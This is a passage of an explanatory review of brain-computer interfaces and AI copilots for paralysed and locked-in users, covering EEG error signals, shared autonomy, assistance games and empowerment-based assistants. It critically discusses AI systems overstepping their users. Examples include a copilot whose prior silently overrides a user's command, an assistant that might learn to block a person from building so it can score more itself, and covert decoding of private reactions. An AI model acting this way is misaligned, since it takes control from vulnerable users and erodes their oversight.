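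Iturrate and colleagues suggest storing the behaviours a device has learned and using error signals to choose between them. In another experiment, described in the 2022 review, members of the group avoided separate calibration by using a list of 25 possible goals. For each goal, the software worked out which moves the user would see as mistakes, and it favoured the goal that best explained the EEG. Eight volunteers reached their first target after 165 moves on average, compared with 306 in simulations that calibrated first. But the device went to more wrong targets, 1.5 per person instead of 0.1.

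### How much weight to give the signal

A robot can also combine brain signals with an ordinary reward for completing its task. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, did this with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to carry an object past obstacles. Its reward at each step was

task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the chance that an observer would see the last action as a mistake, and α is the weight given to the brain signal.

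| Weight α | Success rate (± spread) | Mean collisions (± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The researchers think the higher weights amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm too cautious. This would explain why the highest weight gave both the fewest successes and the fewest collisions. But the spreads are so wide that a repeat could easily produce a different order. A success rate with a mean of 0.37 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.48, so a spread of 0.45 means the arm almost always succeeded in some tests and almost always failed in others. The gain from 0.22 to 0.37 would be well within chance if each figure came from five independent training runs,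 and borderline if each came from 60.

By contrast, the highest weight worked best in an experiment that two of the same researchers had published a few months earlier. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The two experiments turned p into a reward differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable. Together, the experiments suggest that developers have to find the right weight for each task, and they give little reason to prefer 0.3 in general.

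There is still a good theoretical reason not to trust the decoder too much. Its consistent misreadings add up instead of averaging out as random ones tend to. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and takes 100 steps, and the decoder slightly misreads the movements involved, giving an average p of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for standing still. Finishing then lowers the brain reward by 2.5α, where α is the weight on that reward. At a weight of 0.3, the loss is 0.75, so the arm still gains by finishing. At 0.5, the loss is 1.25, so the arm does better by standing still.

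Both experiments used EEG recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. That robot apparently turned its head either in the direction the person had chosen or in another direction. The papers describe feeding these recordings to the decoder during training, but not how the software matched a recorded reaction to what the arm had just done. The results are therefore weak evidence that a person's own reactions could teach this arm.

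### Reactions to pictures

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to decide when an image generator should try again. Ten healthy people looked at pictures made from written prompts and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A classifier predicted their ratings from EEG with 80.7% accuracy, or about 0.29 bits of information per picture. When it detected dissatisfaction, another model criticised the picture and rewrote the prompt, without any information about what the viewer disliked.

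With one generator, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 39% to 80%. But the researchers compared the final pictures only with the first attempts, so they didn't show how much the brain signal added. Rewriting every prompt a few times without EEG might have improved the pictures just as much.

Performance in everyday use may also be lower than 80.7%. The researchers discarded pictures that a person rated differently the second time, which removed many of the difficult cases. They also located the relevant two seconds of EEG by counting back from the button press. Their intended users include people with ALS, some of whom can't press a button, so the software would need another way to tell when they were judging a picture.

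### Surprise or disapproval

An ErrP may show that an event was unexpected, not that the user disliked it. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* describes a theory in which the brain produces the signal whenever an expected event does not happen, whether the result is good or bad. Errors are rare in most experiments, so they are usually surprising. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* supports this theory. When people expected someone to make a mistake because that person held a false belief, a correct response produced one of the strongest signals.

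In the 2015 experiment, about half of the cursor's moves were wrong at the start of a run, so wrong moves were no rarer than right ones, yet the classifier was already about as accurate as it was later. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the classifier's accuracy. But the volunteers may still have expected the cursor to head for the target, which would make wrong moves surprising even when they were common.

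The difference would matter more over months of use. If a robot always puts a cup down too far away, the user may come to expect it and stop reacting, and the software would count each repetition as a success. The software could also count a clever shortcut as an error because it surprised the user. An occasional deliberate rating could catch both problems.

Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, tried to use the signal in conversation. They trained classifiers on two people's reactions to a cursor moving towards or away from a target, with accuracies of 67% and 64%. An AI then read out sentences whose last word was more or less expected, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold". The classifier's output fluctuated throughout the conversation, with no clear response to those words.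 Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a listener may find a word odd without disagreeing with it. Still, a classifier trained on reactions to a cursor can't be assumed to work for speech.

The brain's response to an error can depend on the pictures used. In *Yes or no?* (Berkmush-Antipova, Syrov and colleagues, 2024), 23 healthy people imagined a picture and a computer pretended to guess it. Wrong guesses produced a clear negative peak when the pictures showed objects, animals or faces, but not when they showed numbers. A later positive peak was more consistent.

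### Predicting the reaction from a camera

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used EEG only for the initial recordings. The researchers recruited 32 healthy people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed data from 20, excluding the others because of motion sickness or poor engagement. When the car in front braked without warning, the researchers measured the P3, a brain wave that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds later and resembles the one used in P300 spellers. They then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether the wave would be strong, and its predictions were 82% accurate. A simulated self-driving car lost reward whenever the network predicted a strong wave.

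In the braking task, the EEG-based car scored 79 out of 100 for driving. A car trained without human feedback scored 16, and one trained on 2,000 comparisons of short driving clips scored 66. The comparisons took three people about ten hours. The 13-point difference between the EEG-based and comparison-based cars could easily be due to chance, because their scores had spreads of 31 and 39 points.

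The P3 is an even less direct sign of disapproval than an ErrP. It was stronger when participants had to brake than when software braked for them, so it partly reflected the effort the situation demanded. The network may have just learned to recognise a car braking ahead. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a network trained to recognise braking without EEG, which would have shown whether the brain data helped.

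Such a network can be a useful prior for an assistant, but it doesn't respond to the current user. By the measure used in the earlier blinded test, the user would contribute zero bits, because changing their reaction while keeping the camera image fixed would leave the reward unchanged. An assistant could take the user's reactions into account by combining the network's prediction with live EEG. Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that the user dislikes a movement, but a live classifier with 73.8% accuracy detects no error. The chance falls to 59%. If the classifier detects no error in a second reaction, and its mistakes on the two reactions are independent, the chance falls to 34%.

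### People with disabilities

Nearly all the reinforcement-learning studies in the 2022 review used healthy volunteers, as did the experiments above. Some evidence suggests that the signal also occurs in people with disabilities. Iturrate and colleagues cite a study led by Spüler in which error signals improved a P300 speller for both healthy people and people with severe motor impairment. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants with a spinal cord injury* (2020) extends the work to another group, using a generic classifier instead of one built for each person, which could spare users the long calibration.

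People who can't see well, like the German man, would need sounds or touch instead of a moving cursor. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list an experiment in which 18 healthy people received visual, auditory or tactile feedback about their own mistakes, so vision may not be essential. But those people could move, and it is still unclear whether someone who has been completely locked in for months would produce a usable signal.

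### Feedback that the user can't withhold

Kim, Shin and Lee consider it an advantage that ErrPs are automatic and involuntary. This also takes a choice away from users, who can decline to rate an answer but can't easily decide not to react to it. Someone who can move can still look away or take off the electrode cap, but a completely locked-in person can't.

These reactions could also reveal things a person hasn't chosen to share. The computer in the guessing game picked its pictures at random, but a real system could show one picture after another and detect the reaction to a correct guess. Identifying one of seven equally likely pictures takes 2.8 bits, or at least 17 reactions at 0.17 bits each. In principle, someone could use the same method with the names of relatives or statements about care.

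A reaction within half a second also isn't a considered decision. A user might react badly when a carer suggests going outside, then decide it's a good idea. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent and safeguards against decoding private mental states, and want such systems to support rather than replace deliberate decisions. An assistant could do this by letting any deliberate answer overrule the EEG.

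Consent has to come through a signal that the user controls, such as a switch or the German man's tones. The assistant could ask before each session whether it may learn from the user's reactions, and treat silence as a refusal. With the German man's accuracy of 86.6%, an assistant that asked once would misread a "no" as a "yes" 13.4% of the time. If the errors were independent, requiring two yeses would cut this to 1.8%, but the assistant would then recognize a real "yes" 75% of the time.

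## Copilots that infer the goal from weak signals

Error signals can show that a machine has just done something wrong. Scalp EEG can also show roughly which way a person is trying to move, but the signal is usually too noisy to steer a robot arm to a small block. Shared autonomy compensates for the noise by combining the user's commands with the machine's estimate of the goal, so users can do things that their signals alone would not allow. But if the estimate is wrong, the machine works against them.

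### A decoder and two copilots

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and others at the University of California, Los Angeles describe such a system in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). A decoder turns EEG into movement, while one AI copilot helps control a computer cursor and another helps control a robot arm.

To train the decoder, the researchers asked people to perform or attempt movements, such as moving the left leg, over and over for 20 seconds. A neural network learned to tell the movements apart. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then gave the speed and direction of the cursor or arm.

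Eye movements produce large electrical signals, so a decoder that seems to detect an attempt to move left may only be detecting a glance to the left. The UCLA team therefore added a training task in which the direction of gaze was unrelated to the attempted movement. The words "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, and the cursor moved towards them when the decoder detected the left-leg signal. The researchers could not reliably infer the words' location from the network's internal activity, which is good evidence that the network wasn't relying on eye movements.

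In the cursor test, a target appeared at one of eight places around a circle, and the user had 24 seconds to reach it and stay on it for half a second. The cursor copilot is a small neural network with a memory of recent events, which learned by trial and error to guide the cursor. A network trained on this task can learn that there are only eight possible targets. Choosing one takes at most 3 bits of information, much less than steering the cursor all the way to it.

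The arm copilot uses a camera and an object-recognition model to find blocks and the crosses where they should go. The user steers the arm over the table. When the arm comes within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the copilot automatically lowers the arm and picks the block up. It puts the block down when the arm gets equally close to a cross.

### Results for four people

Three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down took part in the full study. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved the paralysed man's cursor performance 3.9-fold and the others' 2.1-fold. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he moved four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes with the arm copilot, and could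 not complete the task without it.

The paper's supplement also gives results for a shorter task, moving one block to one cross.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

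Someone choosing a block and a cross at random would succeed in about two of 32 trials, so the paralysed man was clearly influencing the arm, but he failed more than two-thirds of the time. He could finish the four-block task because it let him pick up a misplaced block and try again, while the shorter trials ended as soon as he put a block down anywhere.

The 3.9-fold gain comes from one person whose signals the decoder could read. The team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, then stopped because their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough EEG. The researchers tested only leg movements with paralysed participants, and note that other actions might have worked. Another person with a spinal cord injury controlled the cursor but left for personal reasons. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer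 interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), says that the study had no control group and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

Steering is also a slow way to communicate a choice. If each block goes to a different cross, there are 576 ways to choose the order and the destinations, which is 9.2 bits. The paralysed man therefore conveyed what he wanted at about 1.4 bits a minute. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration* describes an arm that people controlled with 15 commands, selected using EEG and eye signals. When computer vision took over part of reaching for a drink, the average number of commands fell from 29 to 9, and the time spent giving them fell from three minutes to one.

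### How a prior can outvote the user

The UCLA researchers told participants which block to move, so the copilot had no basis for rating one block a more likely target than another. At home, a copilot could learn that its user usually wants water, which would speed up most requests and slow down unusual ones.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe systems that keep a probability for every possible goal and update it with each signal. The rule is

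belief in a goal ∝ prior × likelihood of the signals if the user has that goal

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, the software rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a robotic arm can fetch water, a phone or a photograph, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the user wants the photograph. Each signal points to the object the user wants 70% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time. The table shows the probability assigned to each object if every signal is correct.

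| Signals for the photograph | Water | Phone | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 92% |

Water starts out 6 times as likely as the photograph. Each correct signal multiplies the photograph's odds relative to water by 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7, so two are enough to make the photograph the more likely goal.

Suppose the signals are only 40% accurate and point to each wrong object 30% of the time. Each correct signal then multiplies the odds by 4/3. Six correct signals multiply the odds by 5.6, which isn't quite enough, so the user needs seven.

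At that accuracy, seven correct signals in a row would happen only about once in 600 attempts. In practice, signals for the photograph have to outnumber signals for water by seven. This lead grows by only 0.1 per signal on average, so reaching it takes about 70 signals. At 70% accuracy, the photograph needs a lead of only two and gains 0.55 per signal, so about four signals are enough. Someone who sends one signal a minute would therefore need about four minutes at 70% accuracy but more than an hour at the lower accuracy, and for most of that hour the software's best guess would be water.

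The software also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the signals are. If they are 70% accurate but the software still uses an estimate of 40% from a bad day, it will require a lead of seven, which takes about 13 signals instead of four. Overestimating accuracy would make the software too quick to act on a misfire.

### Mixing two sets of commands

The software also has to turn these beliefs into movement. Farhadi and colleagues give a common formula:

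final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. Many systems raise α as their estimate of the goal becomes more certain.

Suppose the photograph is on the left and the water is on the right. The user steers left at 10 centimetres a second, and the copilot steers right at the same speed. If α equals the copilot's initial 60% confidence that the user wants the water, the arm moves right at 2 centimetres a second, even though the system has decoded the user's command perfectly. That confidence came entirely from the prior. It would be safer to base α on how much the user's own signals have supported the goal, which would keep α at zero until the first signal arrives.

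The UCLA arm had a milder version of this problem. In four of the paralysed man's seven attempts at the four-block task, the arm acted on a block or cross only if it was close and also scored highest on a formula that combined distance with the direction of movement. Twice, the arm failed to put a block down on a cross that he had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

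### Building a house the assistant can't see

An assistance game is a formal model of the whole problem, including what to do while the goal is still uncertain. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward. The reward depends on a goal, written θ, which only the person knows at first. The assistant sees both players' past actions and chooses its own to maximise the expected value of

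Σ γᵗ R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here R is the reward at each step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their rating, so the assistant gains nothing by making bad work look good. It can also benefit from waiting if the person's next action will reveal something useful.

Researchers had mostly studied assistance games with around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one, built in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and starts building it, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Each block placed or removed correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

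There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits, or more than four hours at the German man's 5.2 bits a minute. But the houses come from a collection that people designed, so they have regular walls and roofs, and the assistant can infer much of a house from a few blocks.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network suggests promising actions and estimates future reward, as in AlphaZero. It also predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to plan:

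1. It picks a promising action to consider, such as placing a stone block.
2. It draws a likely action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If stone has an 80% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40%, it loses 0.2.
4. It continues the imagined sequence for further moves, then starts again with other actions. Actions that do well get more attention, and the assistant favours those it has explored most.

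The assistant practises with a simulated person, so the simulation has to be realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulations designed to maximise reward built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. The simulation they chose imitates 18 recorded sessions with five people and adds some planning. It built 26% in the same time.

### Results with simulated and real builders

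| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in the same game. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that does nothing by default is safe, but it saves the user no effort.

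Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human assistant. They placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

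This is good evidence that planning with an uncertain goal can work, but weaker evidence that it beats other ways of training assistants. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human helper. The researchers didn't test the full method of training on human comparisons, partly because it is hard for a rater to judge single actions in the game, such as whether the assistant should have stepped left or up.

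For someone who takes one action a minute, cutting the number of actions from 245 to 179 would save more than an hour but still leave about three hours of work. Each action in the game can also carry up to 14 bits of information, because there are over 20,000 possible actions, while a switch press carries at most one bit.

A slow user's pauses could also mislead the assistant. A mouse user may pause because the assistant is doing well, but a switch user may pause because they are still entering a correction. In tests with different simulated people, the assistants trained with the least realistic ones did worst, so an assistant for switch users should be trained with a simulation that includes long pauses and misfires.

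### When to act, wait or ask

Neither the UCLA arm copilot nor AssistanceZero can ask a question, and they decide when to act in different ways. The arm copilot acts without checking once the arm is close to a block or cross, then waits at least five seconds before starting another action. AssistanceZero decides based on expected reward. It can dig a foundation early because that takes little knowledge of the house, but it needs specific information from the person's actions to add decorations.

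Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for chatbots in which messages count as actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the answers could help it complete the task. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary training on single responses discourages such questions.

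The best choice depends on what a mistake costs the user. Suppose that fetching the right object saves the user 4 minutes and fetching the wrong one costs 12. If the copilot's belief in its best guess is b, acting saves on average

4b − 12(1 − b) minutes

which is positive only if b is above 75%. The copilot can also spend a minute asking whether its best guess is right, and the user's answer is correct 86.6% of the time, like the German man's. If it waits, the user carries on as they would without help, which counts as zero. The table continues the example with 70% accurate signals.

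| Signals for the photograph | Best guess | Minutes saved by acting | Minutes saved by asking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | water, 60% | −2.4 | 0.4 | ask |
| 1 | water, 44% | −5.0 | −0.4 | wait |
| 2 | photograph, 71% | −0.7 | 1.0 | ask |
| 3 | photograph, 92% | 2.7 | 2.1 | act |

After one signal, the three objects are so close in likelihood that a single answer probably won't identify the goal. After three signals, the copilot's confidence is high enough that asking a question would take more time than it saved.

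In the Minecraft game, a mistake lowers the score as much as a correct block raises it, so placing a block immediately raises the expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who needs several minutes to undo a mistake would need a higher threshold, which developers could set by increasing the penalty for mistakes. If a mistake wasted 200 minutes in the example above, the copilot should act only when it is more than 98% sure.

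### Overriding the user

Farhadi and colleagues warn that people get frustrated and trust a system less when it often overrides them without a clear reason. They argue that the user should stay in charge, setting the goals and stepping in when the machine goes wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which highly automated systems outperformed direct brain control, but users still preferred to have more control. But the editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a study by Douglas and others in which giving the system more autonomy significantly reduced users' workload without lowering accuracy. A user might reasonably want more help in the evening, when they are tired, than in the morning.

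The UCLA designers see the copilot as a way to give people more control over their lives. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee says such a device would let people do by themselves daily tasks that now require constant help from carers. This is a strong argument for the copilot, because a carer also has to guess what the person wants. Fernández says the copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. That fits the UCLA experiments, where the user had to steer to an assigned block. But a copilot that predicted its user would want water could take control away without anyone noticing.

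Some incentives make an assistant more likely to override the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could place more blocks itself. Sharing the reward removes this incentive, but the assistant can still do the wrong thing if its prior is wrong.

Designers have tried several ways of limiting how much the machine takes over. The *Converging Frontiers* review describes a wheelchair that continually rates how well its user is controlling it and adjusts the user's share of control accordingly. Most users completed about 90% of their trips, but the wheelchair takes more control when they are least able to object. A brain-controlled vehicle has safety limits and a penalty for departing from the driver's command. Drivers failed an obstacle test without this help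 and succeeded 85–100% of the time with it. Another robot plans its own path and lets the user veto the path through an error signal.

*Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* describes a system in which the user makes the choices that matter to them (which food to eat and how big a piece to cut) and the robot does the rest. The designers hope to adjust this division to whatever signals the user has, including signals that worsen over time. Performance could then decline gradually, since someone who can no longer steer might still be able to choose between potatoes and peas. But according to the *Converging Frontiers* review, researchers have tested very few shared-control systems for many hours or over several days.

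### Brain signals and language-model agents

Language models let copilots help with many more tasks than moving blocks. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (Meunier, Žák and colleagues, 2024) tests an early example, EEGChat, in simulated phone calls. When the other person asks a question, GPT-3.5 suggests six keywords. The user picks one by looking at its flickering box, and the model turns it into a full sentence. Other boxes let the user ask for more keywords, correct a mistake, decline to answer or end the call.

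EEGChat therefore prompts the user before every reply. Each choice among its ten boxes carries at most 3.3 bits. Five healthy people achieved their goals, such as booking a table at a pizzeria, in 28 of 30 calls. One of the two failures happened because the decoder wrongly selected "Finished" and ended the call too early. A confirmation step for that box might have prevented this and would have added a few seconds to each call.

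*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should become active partners instead of just processing brain signals. It also calls for reliable models and ethical handling of data. An active agent can compensate for a slow signal, but it can also do more before the user has time to object.

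The picture experiment Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 was part of a broader plan to connect EEG to language models, so that a model would use more computation on its answer when the EEG showed signs of dissatisfaction.

More computation would not help in the three-object example. Suppose the user wants the photograph, and the copilot offers water and correctly detects that the user is dissatisfied. The phone's probability rises to 75% and the photograph's to only 25%, so the copilot offers the phone next. The user has to reject the water and the phone before getting the photograph. If the arm could bring all three objects at once, the copilot wouldn't have to guess which one the user wants.

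## Assistants trained without any feedback from the user

A copilot that brings the water, the phone and the photograph together lets the user choose, and it needs to know almost nothing about the user. Some training methods build on this idea. One searches for the interface that gives the user the most orderly control. Others are designed to keep as many outcomes as possible within the user's reach. In all of these methods, the user never labels a command, rates a result or lists goals.

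### Scoring an interface by its user's commands

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) starts with an interface that turns a user's signals into actions at random. The signal might be a webcam picture of a hand, and the action firing a spacecraft's thruster. The software records each command and what changed afterwards, but not what the user wanted. It relies on one assumption, that people give less noisy commands when an interface makes sense to them.

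The score has two parts. The first is the user's influence, I(x; s′ | s), where x is the command, s is the situation when the user sends it, and s′ is the situation just afterwards. Influence measures how much the command determines what happens next, but it can't identify a good interface on its own. If someone scrambled the keys of a keyboard, each key would still type a different letter, so the user's influence would be as high as before, but the user would struggle to write a word.

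The second part measures how closely the commands follow from the situation:

I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s)

H(x | s) is the noise, or the variation in commands that the situation doesn't explain. A scrambled keyboard increases it, because the user hits wrong keys and tries things out. But low noise alone isn't enough either. An interface could frustrate someone so much that they always sent the same command, which would reduce the noise to zero. Including H(x) prevents this from counting as success, because H(x) is also zero for that user. Even then, the second part would give a good score to someone who steers sensibly at a screen that ignores them, so the method needs both parts. Their sum is

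[H(x) − H(x | s)] + [H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)] = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

which is the mutual information between the command and the change from s to s′.

The two H(x | s) terms cancel, so the sum penalises noise only if the change doesn't reveal which command the user sent. On a keyboard, the letter that appears always reveals the key. The normal and scrambled keyboards therefore both score H(x), and a confused user who hits keys at random could even score higher.

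In practice the software only estimates the score, using a small neural network. The network learns to tell real combinations of command and change from false ones, in which the software has swapped in a command from another moment. It trains briefly on little data, and regular commands are probably easier for it to learn. This may be why the method favoured easier interfaces in tests.

### Old recordings, a rotated mouse and a hand

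Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier experiments in five domains. These were gaze typing with X2T, the light-switch and bottle tasks from ASHA, and two studies of people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, on a keyboard. The score predicted how well people did in four of the five domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the score put the interfaces in exactly the right order, and 0 that it was useless.)

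In one of the Lunar Lander studies, the correlation was strongly negative at first. The software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so each command had little effect on the next moment. But players who didn't crash had more influence over where they landed. When Reddy and colleagues compared commands with the end of each game instead of the next moment, the correlation became positive. They made the same change for the bottle task. Someone setting up an interface for a new user would have to choose the time span without knowing the true results.

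In every domain, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score. This is limited evidence, because most of the studies compared only two interfaces. Excluding the two domains with the adjusted time span, random guessing would pick the better interface in all three remaining domains one time in eight.

Reddy and colleagues then used the score to train an interface:

1. The software picks an interface at random.
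2. The user makes ten attempts at whatever they are trying to do.
3. The software estimates the score from those attempts.
4. It uses all the scores so far to choose the next interface, and repeats the process.

Twelve people tried this with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. They had to move a cursor to a target, and the software had to find a good angle. In under 30 minutes, it found angles that let people reach targets much faster than random ones did. The score correlated closely with how well people actually performed (rank correlation 0.87).

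For some people, though, the software settled on a rotation of 180 degrees, so that moving the mouse left sent the cursor right. Participants found this fairly easy to reverse in their heads, and found 90 degrees the hardest. The score can therefore lead to an interface that people can learn to use but wouldn't necessarily choose. When asked whether the system had improved over time, participants rated their agreement at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for random angles, but their feeling of control didn't improve significantly.

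In the last test, the player controlled the game Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The software had to set eight numbers that linked the distances between the player's thumb and fingertips to the thrusters. After 200 games, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. He could fire the right thruster by touching his index finger to his thumb, but he couldn't fire the left one without the main engine, so he alternated between them. The only player was the paper's first author, so a newcomer might need much longer.

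Reddy and colleagues suggest trying the method with locked-in people. The mouse test used up to 300 attempts to find a single number. If each attempt took only one command, someone who sends one command a minute would need five hours for 300 attempts.

### When illness makes the commands noisy

The method treats noisy commands as a sign of a bad interface. In someone with ALS, the noise may come from tired muscles or a slipped electrode. If the noise stays constant, the better interface still tends to score higher, though by a smaller margin. If the signal changes while the software is comparing interfaces, the software may pick the worse one.

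The interfaces in the table are invented, and the table uses only the part of the score that measures how closely commands follow from the situation. A target appears equally often on the left and the right. The user chooses the correct command 95% of the time with the easy interface and 75% with the confusing one. The signal then registers that choice accurately 100%, 86.6% or 70% of the time.

| Interface | Perfect signal | German man's usual accuracy (86.6%) | Bad day (70%) |
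|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.71 bits | 0.34 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Confusing | 0.19 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.03 bits |

If the software tested the easy interface on a bad day and the confusing one on an ordinary day, the two would score the same. The software might then keep the confusing interface, and the user would have to learn it. Retesting an earlier interface from time to time would help, because a drop in its score would show that the signal had changed. Practice tones like the German man's would also reveal such a change.

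### Keeping many futures within reach

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. It was originally defined as the channel capacity between a person's actions and later situations. For example, a wheelchair user who can go to any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a box in the corridor blocks access to four of the rooms, 2 bits remain. A robot that maximises the user's empowerment would move the box without needing to know which room they want.

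*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) uses a version of empowerment called effective empowerment. It measures the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the situations that follow, including those many steps later. This is easier to estimate because the assistant only has to watch the person. But if the wheelchair user stopped trying the blocked corridor months ago, the robot gets no credit for clearing it unless they start going there again.

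Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward a person obtains, J:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here e is about 2.72, and β is how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. Rearranged, the formula gives a minimum for the average reward. Quadrupling E doubles this minimum, though the reward itself may already be well above it. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

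- The person tends to choose actions that bring more reward, to the degree set by β.
- Their possible rewards are spread uniformly over all situations, so no outcome is more likely to be wanted than any other.
- Some behaviour by the person and the assistant makes it possible to reach every situation.
- The measure looks far enough into the future.

The second assumption is the least realistic for an individual. The German man's messages were mostly about his comfort, his family and his speller, and a robot that took this into account could help him more than one that gave every outcome equal weight. Myers and colleagues say that when goals follow another pattern, the method needs a correction that favours the situations people are more likely to want. To apply that correction, the assistant would again need a prior about its user.

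The experiments used simulated people. In one, an assistant moved blocks around a grid while a person tried to reach a goal. In another, based on the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant passed ingredients and dishes to a cook. It learned to follow the cook's lead, adding an onion to a pot after the cook had added one, even though another pot was nearly full. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. Because reward inference did much worse than random moves, this was a poor test of whether an empowerment assistant is better than a well-made one that infers goals.

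### Finishing only the predictable text

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the model guessed wrong. The new assistant, Empower, learns to stop before such a guess.

The assistant's training examples come from finished programs. The software cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text is. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the program so far ends with "for i in". The model gives "range" a probability of 97% and the opening bracket 99%, or 96% together. The next piece is the number of times the loop should run. The model gives the correct number only 50%, which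 lowers the combined probability to 48%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write "range(" and leave the number to the programmer.

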